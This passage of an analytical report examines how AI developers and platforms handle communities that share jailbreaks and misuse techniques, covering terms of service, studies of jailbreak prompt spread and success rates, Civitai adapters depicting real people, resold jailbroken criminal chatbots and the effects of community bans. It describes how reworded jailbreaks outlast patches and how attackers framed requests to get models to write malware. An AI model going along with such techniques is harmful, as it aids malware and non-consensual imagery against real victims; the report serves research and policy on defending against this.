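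Grok's users are also subject to different contracts depending on where they use it. SpaceXSI states that its terms do not cover Grok on X, where X's terms apply instead. So a researcher who has SpaceXSI's written consent to test Grok would be wise to ask X as well. X's contract has included a ban on attempts to "probe, scan, or test the vulnerability of any system or network", as quoted in Dr_Jeff's note *You are prohibited from attempting to gain unauthorized access* on a website that reviews terms of service.

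X has since replaced the January document. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service* records a version dated 9 October 2026, so anyone relying on the January wording should check it against the newer text.

### Reddit, GitHub and Discord

General hosts write rules mainly to protect their own services and users, so those rules don't clearly cover jailbreaks for another company's model. When Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, it cited Rule 8, which PiunikaWeb describes as usually covering "interfering with the normal use of Reddit". Jailbreaking ChatGPT doesn't obviously do that. Some users speculated that Reddit was influenced by its data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI.

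PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub, a code-sharing site, was "pulling repositories", the project folders where people publish their work. The article didn't name any repository or rule, so it is weak evidence of what GitHub forbids. Discord leaves reports first to whoever runs a public server, so jailbreakers who run their own server make the first decision about posts they want to keep up.

A host can more easily justify removing a post when its purpose breaks the host's rules or the law, as with an advertisement for a nudification bot, whichever company's model is involved. If a moderator uses a rule about interfering with Reddit to remove a prompt that makes a chatbot discuss lock-picking, the moderator will have trouble explaining the decision to the person who posted it.

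Google and X are unusual because each hosts user posts and is closely tied to a model. Either could forbid posting misuse techniques for any company's AI and enforce that ban on its own platform. The clause X added in January is much narrower and protects only X.

### Marketplaces and resellers

Developers can put more pressure on a business that needs their model. Google and SpaceXSI both forbid "providing services that encourage others to violate these terms". SpaceXSI gives the example of a website that sells forbidden outputs from its model. A marketplace that lets visitors run a jailbreak on Grok before they buy it would break this rule, and SpaceXSI could close its account. If the marketplace only lists text and has no account with any developer, a developer can only ask for the listing's removal, as any outsider can.

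Resellers face tighter rules. Anthropic bans anyone from reselling or passing on access to Claude without its permission. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for any "model-access intermediary", meaning a service that lets other people use OpenAI's models directly. An ordinary app doesn't need this approval merely because it uses OpenAI's models for some of its features.

This could help with the Telegram bots that Jarvis investigated, if he is right that some of them only forward each request to a larger service. OpenAI could close such a bot's account because the operator never asked for approval, without needing evidence of what the bot's customers were doing. The operator would presumably reply that the bot is an app with features of its own, and OpenAI would then need to show that the bot makes forbidden images. OpenAI's usage policies ban non-consensual intimate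 content in any case.

In November 2022, the month it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications, according to the change log in its usage policies. It said at the time that it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. It now requires prior approval again for a narrower group of businesses, perhaps because it can learn little from monitoring about the individual customers behind a reseller's account.

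### Penalties

Anthropic lists the widest range of penalties. It can warn users, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. This lets the company treat a first curious attempt differently from a month of attempts to get help with malware. It also forbids banned users from returning through another account, and other people from giving them access.

Google can impose a much heavier penalty because a Google account often holds a person's email, photographs and documents as well as their access to Gemini. According to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their AI products, their whole Google account or both if they repeat them. The risk of losing ten years of email should deter people more than the risk of losing a chatbot, but a mistaken ban would also do far more damage. That is a good reason to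 restrict only the AI products in all but the worst cases. Google promises advance notice, an explanation and a chance to respond when reasonably possible, unless these would cause harm or compromise an investigation.

By contrast, SpaceXSI can end an account without notice if it decides, "at our sole discretion", that the user broke its rules. All four companies let users appeal.

A person who appears in a nudified picture has no such procedure in these contracts. Google states that its terms create no legal rights for other people, "even if others benefit from that relationship". The victim can report the user but can't insist that Google enforce its rules. OpenAI and Google also reserve the right to act later if they don't act at once, so a jailbreaker who has gone unpunished for a year can't assume that the company has accepted the behaviour.

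### What companies publish about enforcement

A written ban doesn't show that anyone enforces it, and companies' public accounts of enforcement describe their methods more than their results. Google's help page explains that automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, including attempts to get round safety protections, but it doesn't give the number of accounts Google has restricted. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated detection and states that the company revokes access when it finds someone trying to use its tools to plan violence. The statement concerns what individual users do with ChatGPT, and "community" in its title means the public, not a forum.

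Companies also publish threat reports on specific cases of misuse they have found. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cites the company's first such report as background to a new section of rules on hacking and malware, which suggests that the company changes its policy based on what it learns from enforcement. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic also trains its models on conversations it flags for safety review, even when the user has opted out of training. A person who tries a jailbreak from Reddit on Claude may therefore unintentionally help Anthropic block it.

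Outsiders can learn little about communities from figures on individual accounts unless the developer connects the two. Suppose a company announced that it had banned 100,000 accounts in six months. If spammers had created 95,000 of them automatically, an outsider could learn almost nothing from the total about how the company treats people who trade jailbreaks. Even with a separate count for jailbreaking, an outsider couldn't tell whether 5,000 people had each found their own wording or had all copied one post.

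Developers could publish more useful numbers. For each technique staff find in a public forum, a company could report how long it took to block the wording and how many accounts tried it before then. OpenAI could also report how many members of its Discord server it has suspended from ChatGPT for posting or using a jailbreak.

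## What measurements of the communities and marketplaces show

Developers publish little about how their customers use shared techniques, so researchers have mostly counted what outsiders can see, and have found a lot of it: prompts on forums, add-on files on marketplaces and advertisements for paid services. Most people who share a jailbreak do so once, but a small number continue for months and share a disproportionate number of them. None of these counts measures how much abuse the sharing adds.

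### Jailbreaks in 2023

The study by Shen and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but unusually detailed. The team collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from three subreddits, six Discord servers, three prompt websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 jailbreaks, mostly by relying on users' own tags.

At least 803 accounts had posted a jailbreak prompt, and 79% of them did it only once. Another 28 accounts, or 3%, kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They averaged nine prompts each, for a combined total of roughly 250, or 18% of all the prompts. The busiest account shared 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to newer models. If the pattern still holds, suspending a few dozen persistent accounts would affect a noticeable part of the supply, though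 far from all of it.

To see how people refined the techniques, the team grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 "communities", which are families of prompts, not groups of people. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine versions. On average, a family this small lasted 42 days and was shared by two accounts. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and were shared by 24 accounts on seven sources.

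Shen and colleagues put 390 forbidden questions to GPT-3.5, which answered 69% of the time with prompts from the large families and 64% with a sample from the small ones. This difference gives only weak support to their suggestion that the larger families spread because they worked. Of the 129 prompts in the small-family sample, 16 worked more than 95% of the time, so a developer that reads only the popular posts would miss some of the most effective prompts.

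GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions even without a jailbreak, because the "forbidden" topics included legal advice and political lobbying. Jailbreaks made a much bigger difference on illegal activity, where they raised the answer rate from 5% to 52%.

Five jailbreak prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. After OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 in November 2023, the average success rate of the large families of prompts fell from 67% to 10%. The new version refused simple arithmetic when the question came with an old jailbreak, so OpenAI had probably trained a safeguard to detect the prompts. The fix was much weaker against people who reworded a prompt than against those who pasted an old one. Small changes in wording raised the success rate of the best remaining prompt from 48% to as much as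 86%.

New families usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly because they feared detection.

During the year, sharing seemed to move from Reddit and Discord to websites such as FlowGPT. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and FlowGPT became the largest source, with 405 jailbreaks over the whole period. Shen and colleagues think users had started to offer a prompt and a model together as a ready-made service on these sites, and promoted it in the chat groups.

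Part of this shift may be a result of how prompts were tagged. *JailbreaksOverTime*, by a team mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, re-examined a larger version of the same dataset. Removing duplicates left 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks, but only about 900 were general-purpose jailbreaks that would work with any forbidden question. The team excluded 1,036 prompts, all from FlowGPT, because they were single-purpose role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw out explicit content. Such a prompt may well break a developer's rules, but nobody can reuse it to get help with malware. The growth of FlowGPT may therefore partly reflect demand for erotic fiction, and a developer that counted every prompt tagged "jailbreak" would overestimate the danger.

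### Do public techniques still work?

The Berkeley team measured how fast a filter goes out of date, using 19,650 ordinary requests and 3,900 jailbreak attempts dated February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A filter retrained every week on its own earlier judgements missed 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand.

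This result is encouraging for the duty to fix the system, because the filter needed no new human labelling after the first month. But about 3,000 of the 3,900 attempts were simulated. The team drew them from just 76 prompts on the website Jailbreak Chat, and picked a prompt more often if it had many votes or was gaining them quickly. The team also assumed that nobody was trying to beat this filter specifically, though real jailbreakers sometimes would.

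For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) used software to search public English-language posts between January and May 2025 and ended up with 198 distinct prompts. Of these, 42.9% came from Discord, 31.3% from Reddit, 18.2% from GitHub and the rest from security forums. The paper describes the Discord prompts as "first-seen" there, but the study was a snapshot that did not follow prompts from site to site, so it can't show where they started. The percentages also depend on where the software searched.

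The team then made 71 altered versions of each prompt and tried them on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The success rate was only 2.0% overall, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Prompts from Discord succeeded slightly more often than the others, at 2.8%.

A 2% success rate could still be a serious problem, because an attacker needs only one success, and 2% of 71 versions averages 1.4 successes for each prompt on each model. The successes were surely not spread so evenly, and many prompts may have failed in every version. Another analysis in the same paper gives success rates of 11% to 17%, which is hard to reconcile with 2.0%. Developers have also since replaced all nine models. The study is decent evidence that most public jailbreaks failed most of the time in 2025, but I would not rely on its exact figures.

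A third group studied conversations instead of posts. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined six public collections containing 2.2 million conversations with chatbots. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic. They found 36,288 such conversations, or 1.6%. In another 3.3%, the software rated only the user's messages as toxic.

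Creo and colleagues measured features such as vocabulary richness and how much the text could be compressed in a sample of about 104,000 conversations. The jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. In the one collection that covered a long enough period, users stayed about equally toxic, while the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly remained so. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to model updates and doubt that there is an escalating arms race.

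The definition of a jailbreaker makes this weaker evidence about shared techniques than the size of the dataset suggests. It includes users who swear at a chatbot and get sworn at in return, but excludes users who paste in a polite jailbreak and receive a convincing scam email.

Shen and colleagues' data suggest that jailbreaks are harder to write than ordinary messages. If they weren't, many readers of a post could have come up with something similar, and the post would add less than its popularity implies. The average jailbreak in the data was 555 tokens long, or very roughly 400 words, about 50% longer than an ordinary shared prompt. Few people would write that much to a chatbot when they could copy it.

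### Adapters of real people on Civitai

Civitai is a marketplace for image models that people can download and run themselves. Most of its listings are model adapters, add-on files that change what a model produces. The developer of the underlying model can't block these adapters the way it could block a prompt.

Two studies from about the same time found similar numbers of adapters depicting real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" at the end of 2024, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 adapters in January 2025 and found that 33,804, or 15.27%, carried the site's flag for depicting a real person.

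The word "celebrity" is misleading, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the people the adapters depicted and counted 8,243 different people, but this method can recognise only people with some public record, so it would miss a classmate, for example. Hawkins and colleagues labelled a smaller set by hand and found that 96% of the roughly 2,080 adapters of real people depicted women.

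Neither team could establish how many of the adapters people used to make sexual images. Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual images of real people from the site but did not clearly ban the adapters, so uploaders had good reason not to disclose that purpose. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", while 14.5% had the tag "sexy". Sexual or otherwise adult material grew from 41% to 80% of all images on the site between January 2023 and December 2024, although much of it shows fictional characters. One of the 30 most downloaded adapters advertised nudification in its name and had about 363,000 downloads.

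Uploads were again spread unevenly across users. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, half uploaded only one, and a single user uploaded 975.

The host's rules may matter too. Hawkins and colleagues compared Civitai with Hugging Face, whose policy prohibits content that depicts people without their explicit consent. Of the versions of two popular model families that they checked by hand, 18% on Civitai depicted real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. The comparison is rough because the team used different download thresholds for the two sites and limited the Civitai sample to adapters. The sites also attract different users.

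The most useful finding for developers concerns Flux, an image model that Black Forest Labs released for download in August 2024. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to the marketplace Civitai jumped that month, and by December, 44% of new Flux adapters on the site depicted real people. Black Forest Labs could not have deleted those files from Civitai, but it could have seen what some users would do from nearly two years of uploads for an older model, Stable Diffusion. Developers can therefore study a marketplace before a release to anticipate uploads that they will not be able to remove afterwards.

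### Paid requests

Civitai also lets users post "bounties", which are rewards for something they can't make or find. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Most were for an adapter, and 84% were awarded. About 48% were for sexual or other adult content, and by September 2024 such requests made up more than half of each week's total.

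The team identified 323 requests to depict a real person, and 289 of them targeted women. It classed only 24 as adult requests, but someone who requests an adapter of an actress without mentioning adult content can still use it for anything. In three cases the requester claimed to be the person depicted, and in a fourth the requester said it was his wife, but nobody else could check these claims.

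The payments were small. Requesters paid an average of $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for others, for a total of about $27,000 over the whole period. Ghosh and colleagues warn that some requesters also paid people privately, so the true total is higher. The "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted earned only about $1,500 in tips, despite almost 15 million downloads. Unless the private payments were very large, most people who make these adapters must do it for enjoyment, status or their own use, and cutting off the money would not stop them.

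Civitai's enforcement was patchy. The site had a notice for bounties involving a real person, explaining that only work-safe images were allowed and how that person could ask for removal. It appeared on 86% of the non-adult bounties for real people but only 58% of the adult ones. Civitai prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, yet users kept posting them. It extended the ban to the rest of the site in May 2025.

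The study measures what people asked for, not what they did with the result. One person did most of the manual checking, to spare others from seeing the material, so errors in borderline cases are more likely.

### Paid services without restrictions

Some sellers offer a chatbot that will answer anything, usually by subscription, so customers don't need to find a technique themselves. Two services from August 2026 show why it matters what such a chatbot runs on.

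*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found an advertisement for Luciferus, an uncensored AI model, on a hacking forum called Exploit. The advertised price was $35 to $75 a month, though Luciferus's own website lists lower prices. The seller claims to have built the model. Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the model is a version of Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, it supplied code, which Sophos did not run. Luciferus is marketed as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, and its obvious appeal is that no developer can patch it.

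Kriminal, a criminal AI chatbot, is on the open web, indexed by Google, and costs from $12.99 a month. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports that it runs on Grok, based on research by ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes. ThreatDown examined the site's code and concluded that Kriminal buys answers from ordinary AI companies and resells them. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok 4 when asked, but ThreatDown rightly treats this as only suggestive, since an operator can make a chatbot give any name.

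If both findings are right, Grok's developer could cut off Kriminal by closing whatever accounts it uses, but Alibaba has no comparable way to stop Luciferus. Kriminal's operator could then open new accounts or find another supplier.

Resale seems to be the more common business model. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 the market had consolidated around sellers of jailbroken commercial models, though many claimed to offer something independent. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) records an earlier case from June 2025, when researchers traced two versions of WormGPT, a well-known criminal chatbot, to Grok and to Mixtral, a downloadable French model. New names keep appearing, such as MessiahGPT, described in August in Ticong's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*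 (2026).

Someone who shares a misuse technique for free can also go on to sell a product. Maor (2026), writing for the security company Cato Networks, followed a Russian-speaking forum member known as Trim. In March 2026 Trim posted an explanation of how to get Claude Opus to write malware, and by June he was selling a complete AI platform for breaking into computer systems. A developer that had read the March post would have had about three months' warning.

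Some people steal access to AI services. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses data taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released on Telegram in August 2026. The data included thousands of working logins for large technology and AI companies. A thief who uses one of these logins looks to the developer like the legitimate customer. The same problem arose in Microsoft's case against the group it calls Storm-2139.

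Advertisements are poor evidence of use because they show only that someone hopes to sell, and sellers exaggerate. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) concludes that the market has moved past the early excitement over malicious chatbots and that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work such as writing scam emails.

### What the counts leave out

A count of prompts, adapters or subscriptions measures how much material is available, but not how many people used it or would have given up without it. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can count the sexual images made with the adapters, because people download the files and run them on their own computers. Each of the 14.9 million downloads could have been used to make a few images or thousands.

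There is one small piece of evidence about how often people use jailbreaks on text models. While preparing the ordinary requests for their dataset, the Berkeley researchers checked real conversations from a public chatbot service and found 54 general-purpose jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 requests, or about 0.3%. They inspected by hand only the requests that led a test model to give a toxic answer, so they will have missed some. The figure is from 2023, and a rate of 0.3% would mean a great many attempts on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

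Security companies have recently obtained records of criminals' real use of AI, which are better evidence of what criminals do than forum posts. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses prompts to tools such as Claude Code and Gemini that Cisco's Talos group recovered from attackers' own computers. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports a similar find on seven servers that criminals had left exposed. But these records come from criminals who were careless enough to leave them behind, and a log of prompts may not show whether the wording came from a forum.

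Such logs can also support opposite conclusions. Risky Business, a security publication, discusses an attacker who gave Claude vague, unskilled instructions and let it do most of the technical work. The attacker needed only the right way to frame the requests, which a forum post can supply, and this suggests that sharing techniques adds a lot. But Risky Business also argues that the same person could now get similar results from a downloadable model. If so, blocking the technique or deleting the post might have changed little.

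The records that could settle the question exist, but different organisations hold them.

| Who holds the data | What they have | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers that run their own models | Each account's requests and the answers | How many accounts began using a technique after someone posted it, and whether it worked |
| Reddit, Discord and prompt marketplaces | Views, clicks and the time of removal | How many people saw a post before it came down |
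| Sites that generate images from shared adapters | The adapter behind each image | How often people use an adapter after finding it |
| Police, schools and victims' hotlines | Reports from victims and, sometimes, the offender's device | Which tools and posts led to actual harm |

The developer's records are the most valuable evidence of how much a shared technique adds to misuse. Suppose 1,000 accounts try a nudification prompt in the week after it appears on Reddit. The developer could check how many had already tried to undress someone in a photograph, and how many had succeeded. Then it could block the prompt and see what the accounts did next. The post probably added little if 900 came back within days with another method that worked, and a lot if 900 stopped trying, though some of those may have moved to a competitor. Comparing several developers' records would help account for that,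 as would comparing public techniques with ones that researchers had reported privately.

*JailbreaksOverTime* acknowledges that traffic from developers would be the most accurate source for work on detecting jailbreaks, but treats it as unavailable because of privacy. For measurement, the developer could count and publish totals without anyone outside the company reading a conversation, and an independent auditor could check the method.

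OpenAI is particularly well placed to do this for its GPT Store, where users publish custom versions of ChatGPT. Because it runs both the marketplace and the model, it could track visits to a forbidden chatbot's listing, the answers the chatbot gave, and where its users went after OpenAI removed it. No company has equivalent records for adapters that people run at home, and the best evidence will probably have to come from seized devices and from victims.

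## What happens when a community is banned

When a host closes a community, most casual members tend to leave, while a committed minority regroups elsewhere. Researchers have measured this fairly well for hate forums and for the market in paid cyberattacks. Journalists have reported on bans of AI communities, but researchers have so far measured little about their effects, so predictions rest mostly on analogy.

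### Separating a ban's effect from ordinary change

People leave online forums all the time, so a fall in activity after a ban doesn't show that the ban caused it. Suppose members of a banned subreddit wrote an average of 100 comments a month before the ban and 40 after it. Over the same months, similar users elsewhere on Reddit went from 100 to 90, perhaps because of the summer holidays. The banned group fell by 60 and the comparison group by 10, so the best estimate of the ban's effect is a fall of 50 comments a month.

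This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. The assumption fails if the forum was already collapsing, or if a scandal had just brought in new members who would soon have left anyway.

People who get banned are unusual, so it is hard to find a good comparison group. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) compares influencers whom platforms had banned with others who would be banned later. Across 165 bans of 101 influencers, it estimates that a ban cut Google searches for the person by 63% after a year, and views of their Wikipedia page by 43%. The effect was less than half as large for the third of influencers who had attracted the most attention beforehand. Unlike an influencer, though, a prompt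 doesn't need an audience, so if X banned a famous jailbreaker, people might stop searching for the name but keep using the prompts.

When an intervention affects a whole market at once, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. They instead project the earlier trend and seasonal pattern forward and compare the projection with what happened, a method called interrupted time series. This method can't rule out that another event in the same week caused the change.

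### Reddit's bans

In 2015 Reddit closed several subreddits for harassment. The largest, r/fatpeoplehate, had about 150,000 subscribers and existed to mock fat people. Another, r/CoonTown, was a racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues) tracked hateful vocabulary in more than 100 million posts and comments from before and after these two bans. More accounts than expected became inactive, and the people who stayed on Reddit cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%.

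Saleem and Ruths (2018), in *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community*, followed 13,916 people who had commented more in r/fatpeoplehate than anywhere else on Reddit, and an equal number of random users, from two months before Reddit banned the community to two months after. About 1.75 times as many r/fatpeoplehate users as random users stopped commenting altogether. Members opened replacement subreddits and posted their material in other forums, but Reddit's administrators and volunteer moderators stopped this within a day or two.

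The figure of 1.75 is probably too high. The r/fatpeoplehate group included only people who had commented there before the ban, while the random group included anyone who commented during the four months, even people who started after the ban. So even if the ban had done nothing, more of the first group would have gone silent in the second half. The quick failure of the replacement subreddits doesn't depend on that comparison and may be the more useful finding for a host. Closing a forum worked on Reddit partly because staff and moderators kept closing its successors.

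A study of Reddit alone counts someone who leaves for another website as a success. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) therefore followed two communities that built their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for self-described involuntary celibates, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The team compared the 120 days before each action with the 120 days after.

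| Community | People posting, before | People posting, after | Posts and comments, before | Posts and comments, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The number of people fell by half in one case and by 87% in the other, but the amount they wrote changed far less. The team's statistical tests of daily activity around each move found significant drops in posting for both communities. The higher total for the incels' site suggests that activity there started low and then grew.

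Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also matched some people by username across the old and new sites. Those who moved had been among the more active members on Reddit, and they posted less after moving. The new sites had more posts per person mainly because the casual members had stayed behind. On the Trump supporters' site, users also became more hostile toward their political opponents. Most of the changes among the incels were not statistically significant.

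For a community that shares misuse techniques, the number of posts may matter more than the number of people, since each post could contain a method that works. Moving to a new site did little to reduce posting in these two groups over four months.

### The action against Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, runs on its own site, so no single platform could ban it. In August 2022, a Canadian trans activist whom its members had targeted started a Twitter campaign to get technology companies to drop it. Over the next two months, the forum lost, one after another, the companies that protected it from attacks, registered its web addresses and carried its traffic.

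Kiwi Farms went completely offline twice, for about a week each time, before its operator restored it. By the end of 2022, its posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half, according to *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023). During the outages, members talked on Telegram, sometimes writing more messages there than they had on the forum, but they returned quickly once it was back. Activity on the main rival forum didn't change significantly. The publicity also brought in new people. Searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold when the security company Cloudflare withdrew its services, and nearly 1,500 newcomers had posted by the end of the year.

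Vu and colleagues defined the core as the 9% of users who had written about 80% of the posts. Half of the core stayed, while about 87% of the casual users left. The 87% counts every casual user who had posted since the forum opened in 2013, and many of them must have lost interest years before the campaign. The number of daily active users fell by 30% to 50%.

The forum later returned to its old level of activity, at least for a time, before moving mainly to the dark web in mid-2023. The researchers had no data on the harassment itself, so they couldn't tell whether its victims were harassed less.

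### Closing a market for attacks

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. They are a much closer parallel to misuse techniques than hate forums are. For $10 or $20 a month, a customer with no technical skill, often a teenager, can use a tool that somebody else built. Researchers can also measure the harm by counting attacks, whereas the studies of hate forums mostly measured talk. To count them, researchers run decoy computers that look useful to booters and record each attempt to exploit them.

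For years, booter operators advertised in a section of HackForums, a large hacking forum, where customers also compared services and swapped tips. After a phone call with an FBI agent, the forum's owner closed the section on 28 October 2016 and banned booter advertisements. Collier, Thomas and colleagues estimate in *Booting the Booters* that attacks worldwide were then 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks. Attacks on British targets fell by 48% for 15 weeks, while those on Polish targets didn't change significantly.

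After a forum owner closed one section, a measurable harm apparently fell by nearly a third for three months. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants AI developers to press hosts for bans, but there are reasons to discount it. Police had arrested the alleged operators of two well-known booters in the seven weeks before the closure, and in early December an international operation against booter customers led to 34 more arrests. Collier and colleagues, who are cautious about cause and effect, also looked for dips in the data first and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to credit an event that merely happened at the right time.

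Police later targeted the booters directly. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies two rounds of seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
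| FBI seizes 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 addresses, May 2023 | No significant change | None |

The durations are rough. Vu and colleagues say the 2018 effect lasted about six weeks, not ten. Attacks also often dip around Christmas, so the December figures may overstate the effect of police action.

Some operators had prepared for a seizure. One booter that the FBI seized in 2018 had registered a spare address six months earlier, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), and within three days its new site was among the million most popular on the web. The researchers' old login still worked there. After the 2022 seizures, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back.

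The returning sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, but the number of attacks recovered anyway, probably because customers found other booters or new ones opened. A host that judged a ban only by traffic to the banned community's new site could wrongly conclude that the ban had reduced misuse.

The HackForums closure also gradually dispersed the trade. A replacement forum opened a few months later and attracted almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018. Most of the advertising and discussion moved to separate Discord and Telegram channels, each promoting its own service, and no central meeting place emerged. This makes it harder for beginners to compare sellers and for outsiders to see the whole market.

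Other kinds of pressure on booters worked fairly well. PayPal closed accounts linked to them, and at one large service only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, though the service probably stayed profitable. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones kept rising. Police in other European countries later tried the same approach, with mixed results.

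When police seized Webstresser, several smaller booters disappeared too. Collier and colleagues think these smaller services had been reselling Webstresser's attacks. If some Telegram nudification bots also depend on a larger service, as Jarvis suspects, an AI developer that closes that service's account might achieve more than a host that closes a dozen chat groups.

### The bans on AI communities

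Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025 under Rule 8, its rule against interfering with the site. One person complained on X that the community had received no warning. PiunikaWeb reported that former members were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where usually no single company can delete a post. The article was published within hours of the ban and gave no figures, so it can't show how many people moved or how many stopped.

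The events behind the ban are less clear than the rule. WIRED had found a Reddit thread in which people exchanged ways to get Google's Gemini to alter photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. One user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for this edit, and another user supplied it. Mwende (2025) reports in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* that Reddit removed the request and the edited picture after WIRED alerted it, and told WIRED that it had banned the subreddit. Her article doesn't name the subreddit, though the subject and timing fit r/ChatGPTJailbreak, and it doesn't say whether WIRED's questions led to the ban. If they did, Reddit's rule against intimate images made without consent would have been a more natural one to cite.

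WIRED also ran a few tests and found that basic prompts in plain English could still produce such pictures. Where that is true, closing a forum can't achieve much, because people who have never seen it can get the same result by asking.

Civitai's May 2025 ban on content depicting real people had a different weakness. The marketplace could delete its adapters of real people, but not the millions of copies that users had already downloaded. Those copies still work, and users can upload them to other sites. The ban therefore best protects people who did not yet have an adapter made of them, provided that Civitai enforces it better than its earlier ban on paid requests.

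The booter studies suggest a way to judge Civitai's ban. A researcher could count how many of the deleted adapters reappear on other sites and how many people download them there. A large fall in downloads would matter even if every file came back, because most people who want such an adapter can't make one. The researcher would also have to check whether people had switched to nudification bots, as booter customers seem to have switched sellers.

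### An illustration with 200,000 members

Suppose Reddit bans a jailbreak forum with 200,000 members, 5% of whom are core members, and people leave at the rates reported for Kiwi Farms, which were half of the core and 87% of everyone else. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened to r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

| Members | Before the ban | Leave | Remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
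| Core | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 190,000 | 165,300 | 24,700 |
| Total | 200,000 | 170,300 | 29,700 |

The forum shrinks by 85%, and the core rises from 5% of the members to 17%. That rise depends heavily on the assumption that 87% of casual members leave, which is probably too high. If only half of them left, 100,000 people would remain and the core would still be 5% of the members.

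When a hate forum loses 85% of its members, the harm should fall a good deal, because much of it comes from what members keep posting. But shrinking a community that shares misuse techniques doesn't make it much safer if its discoveries leak out quickly. If one of the 5,000 core members who remain writes a nudification prompt that works, all 29,700 people still in the group could use it that evening. If one of them copies it to a public website, the 170,300 who left could use it too.

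If new prompts leak slowly, the ban cuts the audience for each one by 85%, at least for a while. The delay can last for months, as it did in Shen and colleagues' data when users of one jailbreak family kept it off public sites. A ban probably reduces the spread of techniques more than the number of people inventing them, because most inventors are in the core and half of the core stays.

### How far the comparison holds

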